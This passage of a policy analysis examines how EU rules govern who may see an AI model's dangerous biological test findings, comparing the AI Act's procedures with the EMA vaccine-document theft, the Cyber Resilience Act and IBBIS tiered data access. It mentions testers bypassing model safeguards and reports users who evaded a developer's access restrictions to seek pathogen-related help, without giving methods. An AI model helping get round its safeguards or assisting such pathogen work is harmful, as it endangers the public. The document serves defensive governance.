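These two decisions bind people who handle the Commission's information. Other EU bodies have their own rules, such as the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre's *Decision No GB/2024/10* (2025). In March 2022 the Commission proposed a single regulation for all of them. It would keep classified information separate and sort the rest into three levels (public use, normal and sensitive), according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)119*.

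The proposal has moved slowly. The European Parliament's *Opinion in the form of a letter* (2025) came three years after the proposal. In June 2026 the Parliament was still preparing its first-reading position, according to BILL's *Information security in the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the Union*, a page on a legislative tracking site. The regulation would apply only two years after entering into force, so even with a quick agreement, the present rules would remain until about 2029.

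The lack of this regulation affects the AI Office less than smaller bodies, because the Office already has the Commission's rules. The regulation would help the Office mainly when it shared a document with another EU body, since both would use the same categories. It would not set rules for national market surveillance authorities.

### The theft of vaccine documents

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, was reviewing the first COVID-19 vaccines when it announced on 9 December 2020 that it had suffered a cyberattack. Pfizer and BioNTech said the same day that intruders had accessed documents from their application. Moderna later reported that the intruders had also accessed documents about its vaccine.

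Pfizer and BioNTech said that nobody had broken into their own systems. The thieves took copies held by the regulator. Similarly, a provider of an AI model could encrypt its biological tests and vet its staff, but the results could still leak from the AI Office.

In January 2021 some of the documents appeared on the internet, including internal EMA emails from November about the assessment of the vaccines. According to the agency, the perpetrators had altered some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. *The BMJ*, a medical journal, received copies, as did other journalists and academics. It reported that the genuine emails showed EMA staff were worried about the quality of some early commercial batches of the Pfizer vaccine. The agency said the company had since resolved the problem.

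To show what was false in the altered emails, EMA would have had to discuss what was true, and some of that was confidential. The AI Office could face the same problem if someone published a doctored transcript that made a model look much more dangerous, or much safer, than the real transcript did.

EMA's investigation found that the breach was limited to one computer application and that the intruders had mainly looked for data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. Dutch police opened a criminal investigation. In March 2021 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, citing anonymous sources close to the inquiry, attributed separate intrusions to Chinese and Russian spies. It reported that the Russians had bypassed the agency's two-factor authentication and had access for more than a month. EMA did not confirm who was responsible.

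If the newspaper was right about the method, the theft is a reason not to rely too heavily on EU SEND's two-factor login. It also shows that what officials write about a company's document needs protection, as well as the document itself. An official's email explaining why a transcript worries her could contain the most useful part of the transcript, in fewer words and with her expert judgement added.

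Most of the damage at EMA was to trust and commercial confidentiality, and the agency could answer the false claims and carry on with its work. But if correct instructions for enhancing a pathogen leaked, an explanation from the AI Office would do little to help.

### Cybersecurity in EU institutions since then

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending and management, concluded in a special report of March 2022 that the EU's institutions and agencies were not prepared enough for the cyber threats they faced. Significant incidents had increased more than tenfold between 2018 and 2021. Fewer than a third of the bodies made cybersecurity training compulsory for managers responsible for systems containing sensitive information.

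Those results cover small agencies as well as the Commission, which can afford far more specialists, so they don't show how well the AI Office protects its files. But the Office shares information with people outside the Commission, and the auditors warned that the institutions' systems are connected, so a weakness in one can expose others.

The auditors wanted binding rules, and legislators moved faster on cybersecurity than on information security. The Parliament approved a cybersecurity regulation by 557 votes to 0, with 27 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *High common level of cybersecurity at the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies*. The regulation requires each EU body to set up its own framework for managing cybersecurity risks. It has applied since January 2024, but the Commission has confirmed at least two breaches since then.

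On 30 January 2026 the Commission found traces of an attack on the system it uses to manage staff mobile phones. The attackers may have obtained some employees' names and phone numbers. The Commission said it contained the attack within nine hours and found no compromised phones.

In March 2026 the Commission confirmed that intruders had taken data from the cloud infrastructure behind its public websites. It said its internal systems were not affected. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer emergency team, traced the breach to an access key the attackers had obtained through a tampered version of Trivy, a widely used tool for finding security flaws.

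Neither attack is known to have reached a provider's file under the AI Act. The first attack caused a fairly minor loss, and the nine-hour response was good. The second is more worrying for biological findings because the weak point was a supplier's software rather than a careless person in Brussels, and confidentiality declarations do nothing to fix weak software. Keeping the transcripts on a few computers with no internet connection would help much more.

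### Software flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

A method for getting past a model's safeguards resembles an unrepaired software flaw, since anyone who learns of it can use it until the developer fixes it. The EU recently had to decide how many authorities should hear about unrepaired software flaws.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, such as routers, phones and software. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that a malicious actor is exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the flaw and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

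The manufacturer sends these notices through a single online platform to both ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a national computer security incident response team, normally in the country where the manufacturer takes most of its decisions about product security. That team must pass the notice on without delay to its counterparts in every other member state where the manufacturer has indicated that the product is available. A notice about a popular phone would probably reach teams in all 27 member states.

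More than 50 cybersecurity experts criticized an earlier version of this duty in an open letter of October 2023. They included Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet. They warned that dozens of government agencies would have a running list of unfixed flaws, which would be a tempting target for thieves. They also warned that governments might use the flaws for spying, and that researchers might stop looking for flaws if the ones they found were disclosed too early.

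The signatories proposed that companies report a flaw only after a fix was available, and that the law forbid agencies from using the reports for intelligence or surveillance. A good argument against the first proposal is that if criminals are already using a flaw to break into hospitals, an early report may let the authorities warn the hospitals before the manufacturer has fixed it. How many authorities need the details to give that warning is still an open question.

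Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline, but Article 16 of the final law allows the first national team to hold a notice back:

| Situation | What ENISA receives at first | What other national teams receive at first |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The full notice | The full notice |
| Delay on justified cybersecurity grounds | The full notice | Nothing until the delay ends |
| Particularly exceptional circumstances | The product, the general nature of the exploit, and the fact that someone has raised security grounds | Nothing until the delay ends |

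The first team can use the ordinary delay in exceptional circumstances, in particular when the manufacturer asks for it, and only for as long as strictly necessary. It must immediately tell ENISA why it is withholding the notice and when it expects to send it. Supplementary rules that the Commission adopted in December 2025 also let the first team wait if it has reason to doubt that another team can keep the information confidential, for instance because that team has suffered an attack.

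The third situation applies when exploitation is limited to one country, when immediate circulation would go against that country's essential interests, or when circulation would itself create an imminent high risk. If ENISA then sees a systemic risk to the EU's internal market, it can only recommend that the team release the full notice.

This arrangement is much more careful than anything in the AI Act. Whether another authority can keep a secret is considered before that authority receives the document, and a recipient can know that a notice exists without getting the details. Someone also has to record why information is being withheld and when the delay is expected to end, which makes it harder to hide an embarrassing flaw.

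The content of the notices is also well designed. The 72-hour notice describes only the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and the manufacturer indicates how sensitive it considers the information. The manufacturer can leave the detailed description for the final report, by which time a fix or workaround exists. By contrast, a signatory of the Code of Practice describes the limits of its safeguards in a Model Report while customers are using the model, and nothing in the Code makes the timing of that description depend on a fix.

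The comparison is imperfect, because the Cyber Resilience Act makes companies report a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it, so at least one attacker already knows about it. Only the company's own testers will have found many of the weaknesses in a Model Report, so the case for keeping those from extra readers is stronger.

It is also too early to tell how well the delay rule works. The reporting duty is only a few months old, and no figures on how often national teams withhold notices appear to be public. Teams might delay notices too often out of caution, or hardly ever because of pressure from their neighbours.

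The AI Office could copy the basic idea without new legislation, at least in some cases. When it must give a national authority "the relevant information" about an incident, it could send the model's name, the type of harm and a note that it holds further details. It could release those details if the authority explained why it needed them.

### Tiered access to dangerous research data

The closest precedent for biological findings comes from a scientific journal. Companies that make custom DNA screen customers' orders to prevent anyone from buying the genetic code of a dangerous toxin or virus. For *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues (2025) worked with four of these companies to test whether AI-designed proteins could get past the screening, and to improve it.

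Some could, so the researchers kept the problem quiet at first. They worked confidentially with the companies and other organisations for ten months, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, written by the company's chief scientific officer, who was the paper's senior author. They published only after improved screening was in wide use.

Publication raised a second problem, because other scientists could not check or extend the work without data that might also help an attacker. The researchers consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, some of whom wanted everything made public while others wanted restraint. The researchers decided to publish the paper in *Science* and leave the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation.

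A scientist who wants the material applies to IBBIS, stating her identity, her institution and what she intends to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the application and is supposed to approve only legitimate scientists doing relevant research. IBBIS holds the material in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software, so approval does not automatically give her access to all of it. Before she receives anything, she signs a usage agreement written for her case that includes a promise not to disclose the material.

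The scheme also includes long-term arrangements, which are mostly missing from the AI Act's confidentiality rules. IBBIS can release material once it is no longer dangerous. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation takes over. Microsoft has given IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing and sharing the material permanently.

The most useful feature for an AI developer's test results is that biosecurity experts decide who sees what. Under the panel regulation, the AI Office decides whether a rapporteur's safeguards are good enough, and it need not involve a biologist. The tiers would also be easy to apply to test results, with transcripts in a higher tier than scores.

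Some caution about the scheme's success is warranted. The description comes from a person who helped create it, and Tessa Alexanian, one of the paper's authors, works for IBBIS. Microsoft does not report how many people have applied, how many the committee has refused, or how IBBIS checks that scientists protect their copies. Like the panel's declaration of confidentiality, a usage agreement can't recover a file from a stolen laptop.

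Others have since proposed similar controls for AI itself. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes that access to a biological AI tool depend on how risky the tool is. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses that report alongside a policy article in *Science* about controlling biological data. These proposals concern tools and data that scientists want to use for research. A file of weaknesses in a commercial chatbot has fewer legitimate users, so a custodian could restrict access to it more tightly.

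IBBIS can also refuse access more easily than the AI Office can. If an application looks doubtful, its committee can reject it, and the main consequence is that one scientist can't repeat an experiment. The AI Office can't easily turn away an accused company's advisers, because the company has a right to defend itself. Nor can it easily keep all its evidence from a court that is reviewing a fine. The Office can choose its own experts and contractors much more freely, and could reasonably hold them to the standard that IBBIS sets for strangers.

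## Who would see one biological finding, and whether that is too many

Suppose a company has signed the Code of Practice and released a model in the EU, and its files include a test result showing that the model gives material help with a pathogen-related task. The files also contain the scores, the questions and answers, and a description of how the testers got past the model's safeguards. How many people may see this material depends mainly on which of the Act's procedures brings it to the authorities.

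### The same finding in six procedures

The company must include the finding in its Model Report. The official who supervises the company will almost certainly read it. The rest of the AI Office's safety staff, about 40 people at the last public count, might also read it, as might contractors such as SecureBio if the Office wants a second opinion. All these readers must keep the finding confidential, because the Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies Article 78 to whatever signatories send to the Office.

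When the panel requests documents, more people learn that the documents exist, but most of them get little detail. Suppose a rapporteur wants the transcripts. At least 20 of the panel's 60 members must authorise her request, and they need some idea of what she wants and why. The European Commission's panel regulation does not settle whether she and her two contributors may count among the 20. If they may, at least 17 other members learn of documents they will not read. The AI Board, which represents 27 member states, later learns of the request and the decision from the Office's regular reports, though these need not name the model.

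The finding could also lead to a qualified alert. An alert needs 31 votes if "a simple majority of the members" means a majority of all 60, which is the natural reading. If the panel counted only the members who voted, fewer votes could be enough, but all 60 members would presumably still receive the proposal. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the alert may include information that the panel gathered itself. The secure interface for alerts should also carry the supporting evidence, so the transcripts may be sent with the alert. The Commission must inform the Board of the alert before using its powers. If the AI Office closes the alert instead, the Board may never hear of it.

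If the company never ran the test and an appointed evaluator made the finding, she may at first be the only person who knows. The company may not know, because the Commission can require it to switch off its logs. The Office had to consult the Board's members before evaluating the model, so they will already know that it planned to do so, but not what she found. If the Commission appointed an organisation, her colleagues may also read the answers, and the law does not limit how many colleagues can.

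The finding alone probably does not require an incident notice, because it has not harmed anyone. If a user then poisoned someone with the model's help, the company would have to notify the AI Office, and might also have to notify authorities in one or more member states. It would have to keep records of the incident for at least five years, so the model's answers could still leak from the company after the authorities had deleted their copies.

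In proceedings to impose a fine, a "limited number" of the accused company's outside advisers can see the unredacted file. Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, a developer that voluntarily gave the Commission documents for the case is treated as having agreed to this access. A possible fine also gives the Commission a reason to keep the file longer. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose one, but each request for information restarts the period, up to ten years plus any time in court. The Commission could therefore keep the transcripts for a decade, and the officials in charge of them would probably change several times.

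| Procedure | Who learns that the finding exists | Who may read the detail | Must readers have clearance? | Who can refuse access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report | Almost certain: the supervising official. Possible: about 40 safety staff, contractors, panel members | Anyone to whom the AI Office gives it for their work | No | The AI Office |
| Panel request | Certain: 20 members learn of the request, and the Board learns that someone made it. Possible: all 60 members | The rapporteur, two contributors and the officials who handle the documents | No, but the rapporteur describes her safeguards | 41 members, by withholding their support; the AI Office; the Commission |
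| Qualified alert | Certain: the 31 members who vote for it and the AI Office, plus the Board if the Commission acts. Possible: all 60 members | The AI Office; unclear for members who vote | No | The AI Office for documents it holds; nobody for evidence a member gathered herself |
| Appointed evaluation | Certain: the evaluator and the AI Office. Possible: the company and the Board | The evaluator and perhaps her colleagues | No, but the Commission assesses her security protocols | The Commission; the company has no veto |
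| Incident notice, if harm follows | Certain: the AI Office. Possible: authorities in up to 27 member states | Officials at each authority that receives the full report | Not under the Act, though national law may require it | The AI Office, within limits, for what it passes on |
| Fine proceeding | Certain: the accused company, if the preliminary findings mention it. Possible: its outside advisers | Named outside advisers | No, but they are subject to terms of disclosure | The Commission, in exceptional circumstances |

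Suppose the finding arrives in a Model Report, prompts a document request, and then leads to an alert on which the Commission acts. All 60 panel members, 27 national representatives and about 40 safety officials could learn that the finding exists. That is about 127 people, not counting any colleagues the representatives consult at home. As few as four people could read the detail: one official, the rapporteur and the two contributors. But the rules would also allow many more to read it, because the AI Office can show panel members a Model Report without using the request procedure.

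### How the safeguards compare

Some form of confidentiality applies in every procedure. Officials, panel members and evaluators have duties under Article 78 and the EU treaties, and an accused company's advisers must follow the terms of disclosure. Many procedures also limit how information may be used. A rapporteur may use the transcripts only for the purpose she stated, and advisers may use the file only for the case and related proceedings. The European Union's 2026 amendments similarly limit the use of information the AI Office collects on chatbots and other systems to the purposes of the Act. These limits discourage honest readers from being careless, but they do not prevent theft.

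The other safeguards are less consistent. The Commission must assess an evaluator's security protocols, and the AI Office can turn away a rapporteur whose safeguards look inadequate. Neither has to check an outside adviser's computer or a national authority's systems. The rapporteur's and advisers' access must end after a set time, but the Code sets no such limit for someone at the AI Office reading a Model Report. Evaluators, unlike panel members, have a clear duty to delete data they no longer need.

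Several of the best safeguards each apply in only one procedure. The limit of three outside readers applies only to panel requests. Only the rules on fine proceedings expressly provide for reading documents at the Commission's premises, and only they cover a reader's later employment, for three years after the investigation. They also contain the only test that weighs the harm from disclosure, though it counts only harm to whoever submitted the document.

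None of the six procedures requires a security clearance, although Article 78 requires one for some police documentation.

The rules also rarely distinguish between the four layers of a finding: the conclusion, the scores, the test questions and transcripts, and the weaknesses in safeguards. A Model Report normally contains all four. When a rapporteur gets "the requested information", her two contributors may read all of it. In a fine proceeding, the advisers can see the whole file. The redactions in the company's copy cover business secrets and other confidential information, but don't specifically target dangerous details.

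There are a few exceptions. A company removes safeguard weaknesses from the summary it publishes, but that hides them only from the public. An incident notice separates the harm from the model's answers, but the same authority may receive both at different times. The most useful exception is the rule that a rapporteur may not ask for more detail than her task needs.

### The case for a narrow circle

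A document is more likely to leak when more people can read it. If each of *n* readers independently has probability *p* of leaking it in a year, the probability of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, this is about 4% for four readers and 72% for 127. With *p* at 0.1%, it is about 0.4% for four and 12% for 127. These values of *p* are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often people in these roles leak. But for any small *p*, the risk at first grows almost in proportion to the number of readers.

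This calculation wrongly treats each reader as a separate risk. A hacker has one target if 60 people read a single copy on a Commission computer, but 60 targets if 60 professors each have their own copy. For theft, the number of copies may therefore matter more than the number of readers. Restricting copies would still leave some risk, because a reader can remember a short trick for getting past a safeguard and repeat it to someone else.

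A leak of this kind is also hard to undo. Ciaran Martin, Vint Cerf and the other critics of the Cyber Resilience Act worried about leaks of software flaws, which manufacturers can fix. Their objection is stronger for a correct answer about a pathogen, because nobody can fix or recall it.

The best reply is that a hostile person may not need the document. If the model is public and he can get past its safeguards, he can ask it the same questions himself, and another company's model may give him the same answers, so an ordinary transcript is less valuable to him. The reply is weak when the document contains a method of bypassing the safeguards, which is what he lacks, or answers from a version without safeguards that the public can't use.

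Sharing the finding with even a few officials could noticeably raise the risk of theft, although the company's own employees already hold it, because a thief would presumably target the least protected copy. Signatories of the Code must protect their models against an attacker roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They must also consider threats from their own staff. The AI Act names no comparable attacker for the AI Office, the panel or national authorities to defend against.

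The other argument for a narrow circle is that legislators designed these rules mainly to protect commercial secrets. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) presents confidential disclosure to authorities as a way to protect such secrets without giving up oversight. It cites *RegioJet*, a competition case in which the Court of Justice recognised that national courts may use *confidentiality rings*, which restrict a document to a limited group of people. A company whose pricing data is shared in a ring has a strong reason to object to a careless reader, because the company would bear the loss from a leak. If a biological transcript leaked, most of the loss would fall on people who do not know the document exists and so cannot object to who reads it.

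A ring restricts readers whatever the document contains, which is a point in favour of the present rules, and the AI Office should probably use rings more often. But somebody has to decide who belongs in the ring, and a decision based only on the company's commercial interests could admit people who should not see the biological findings.

### The case for a wider circle

One argument for adding readers is that very few people can judge the finding. Zenner (2025), who works for a member of the European Parliament, made a related point in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, before the Commission chose the panel's members. He criticised the national quotas and asked whether countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply a suitable expert. He wanted specialists who had experience uncovering models' capabilities and risks from outside the leading companies,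 and warned against another group of AI generalists.

Both countries now have a member. But the European Commission's description of the panel's expertise mentions cyber offence, the cybersecurity of providers and the measurement of computing power, without naming biology. At least two members specialise in biosecurity. If both were unavailable or had a conflict of interest, three capable computer scientists might read the transcripts and be unable to tell whether the model's help would work. They could miss a real danger, or raise a false alarm that keeps a useful model off the market.

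Zenner's argument supports choosing better readers, but it does not justify showing the transcripts to all 60 members. Two biosecurity specialists and someone who understands how to test models could assess most findings. The AI Office might want another biologist to check a surprising result, but that adds only one person. If neither specialist could help, the Office would need to look beyond the panel. SecureBio's staff are an obvious choice, provided the Office knows how they will store the file.

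A second argument for telling member states is that they would have to deal with an outbreak or a poisoning, and they can't prepare for a danger the AI Office never tells them about. This concern is not entirely hypothetical. Axadle's *Global AI Rules Urged After Claude Bioweapon Research* reports that Anthropic described five cases of possible biological misuse of its models, involving chikungunya virus, a highly pathogenic bird flu strain, the family of viruses that includes smallpox and mpox, and various toxins. The users had got around restrictions on access from unsupported regions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic banned them, though it could not determine their intentions, and said it published the cases partly to start a conversation with governments.

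Those cases also supply the best reply to the argument. A health ministry that reads about them learns which agents the work involved and that the users hid its purpose. It can alert laboratories or review its vaccine stocks without seeing any of the model's answers. Anthropic also withheld the users' names, because they were working scientists and naming them could have exposed them to harm. An incident notice may also contain such sensitive information, which a ministry preparing for an outbreak does not normally need.

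The strongest argument for letting more people see a finding is that somebody should be able to check both the company and the Commission. The company benefits from describing its test results favourably, and the Commission may have its own reasons for accepting that description. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter also wanted the AI Office to use the unique information it receives to work closely with other countries, while respecting trade secrets and being "mindful of security risks". Gauci has a similar purpose in calling for regulators to see more than they do now.

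The panel is a partial check, but it has little recourse if the AI Office disagrees. The Office must give reasons when it refuses to request documents for the panel, but the panel regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes a qualified alert. At least 31 experts could then think the Office had ignored a serious danger, and confidentiality would prevent them from publishing the evidence.

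Giving partial information to more people would not help much, because 27 national representatives who read only the Office's summary couldn't tell whether it was accurate. A few independent experts could check the summary against the original evidence, but they would need to be free to tell the Board if the Office was wrong.

So 127 people is probably not too many to see the conclusion alone, which some companies publish anyway, but it is far too many to see the model's answers or the weaknesses in its safeguards. For those, fewer than ten readers outside the company would usually be enough. The current rules allow the AI Office to keep the number that low, but mostly do not require it to.

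### Marking and separating the dangerous parts

The easiest improvement would be for the AI Office to mark the biological material as sensitive, which the Commission's security rules already allow. The rules probably also allow the Office to classify the most dangerous passages. But a marking alone would not stop the Office from giving too many people access.

The Office could also ask companies to separate the conclusion from the transcripts. The Code requires signatories to provide random samples from their tests, but it does not require them to put the samples in the same file as everything else. A company could submit a main report with the conclusion and supporting scores, and an annex with the transcripts and safeguard weaknesses. Most readers could then receive only the main report.

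The same approach would work for alerts, since Article 90 requires a description of the facts and the panel's reasons but not transcripts. The panel could put this in its rules of procedure, because the panel regulation lets it adopt more specific procedures for alerts.

A separate annex makes it easier for a thief to identify exactly what to steal. The Office should therefore separate the material only if it protects the annex better than the main report. Keeping both files in the same shared folder would be slightly less secure than leaving the material in the main report.

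### Reading on the Commission's premises

The rules on fine proceedings already provide for this. The AI Office must provide panel members with "secure means" of access, and the regulation's introductory text calls for technical means that operate to "an appropriately high standard". A computer in a locked reading room should qualify. A panel member who objected that a trip to Brussels is not a technical means would probably lose, because the binding article says only "secure means".

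The Commission can set similar conditions for an evaluator in its decision on access to the model. Keeping a Model Report's samples on the company's premises would be harder, because the Commission tells providers in its guidelines to submit the reports through EU SEND, though it could change the guidelines without changing the Act. In proceedings over fines, however, companies must normally transmit documents digitally, so a company could not insist that officials come to its office to read a paper copy.

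A secure facility would cost money, and the 2026 amendments require the AI Office to have adequate resources for enforcement, subject to the normal budget procedure. The Commission is already planning something similar for cybersecurity and wants an EU capacity for evaluating models' cyber capabilities to be running in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre will also build a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity. That platform is partly for sharing knowledge with hospitals, banks and other operators, so the Commission should not simply add biological transcripts to it. The Joint Research Centre, which already helps run the panel's secretariat, could help design a much more restricted facility for biology.

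### A cleared subgroup of experts

The Commission may consider "security concerns" when it appoints panel members to a task. It could therefore keep a small pool of vetted members and, after consulting the panel's chair, choose the rapporteur and contributors for biological files from it. It could do this without a new regulation, but would probably need one to make security clearance a condition of joining the panel, because the current selection criteria do not include it.

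The subgroup could not issue an alert by itself, since the panel regulation requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members. It could read the evidence and recommend an alert, and the other members would decide whether to trust its judgement.

The Commission could vet two or three people fairly easily with its own background checks, unless the document was classified at a grade that required a full clearance. But it might choose people who were unlikely to criticise it. That risk would be smaller if the panel nominated the pool and the Commission could reject a member only on security grounds. The panel's rules of procedure could provide for nominations, but the Commission would still make the final decision on appointments.

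### Delaying what other authorities receive

Current law gives the AI Office more control over how much information it shares than over when it shares it. Article 78 preserves duties to exchange information, and several of them have deadlines, such as 30 days to answer a national authority's request for help with an investigation.

In such cases the Office could send the conclusion on time and hold back a method for bypassing the safeguards until the company had repaired the weakness. It would need to justify withholding the method as a judgement about what was relevant. The Office has more freedom over timing for outside experts' findings about chatbots, because the amendments require it to share those findings with the relevant national authorities but set no deadline.

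The Cyber Resilience Act goes further and lets the national team that first receives a notice withhold it from another team that may not keep it secure. The AI Act has no equivalent rule. The Office could argue that sending a transcript to a badly protected authority would breach its own duty to keep the transcript safe, but that is a weak basis for repeatedly refusing the same country. Legislators would have to amend the AI Act to give the Office a clear power to withhold the information.

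The harm test in fine proceedings would be easier to change because it is in an implementing regulation. The Commission could add harm to public security after consulting a committee of member states, without a vote in the European Parliament. The Commission can also adopt rules on access to the file in cases about the chatbots and other systems that the AI Office supervises. The amendments provide for negotiated disclosure in those cases and mention only the protection of business secrets. The Commission could include public security in the new rules from the start, so that an accused company's advisers would not receive a dangerous transcript just because its author had no commercial reason to object.
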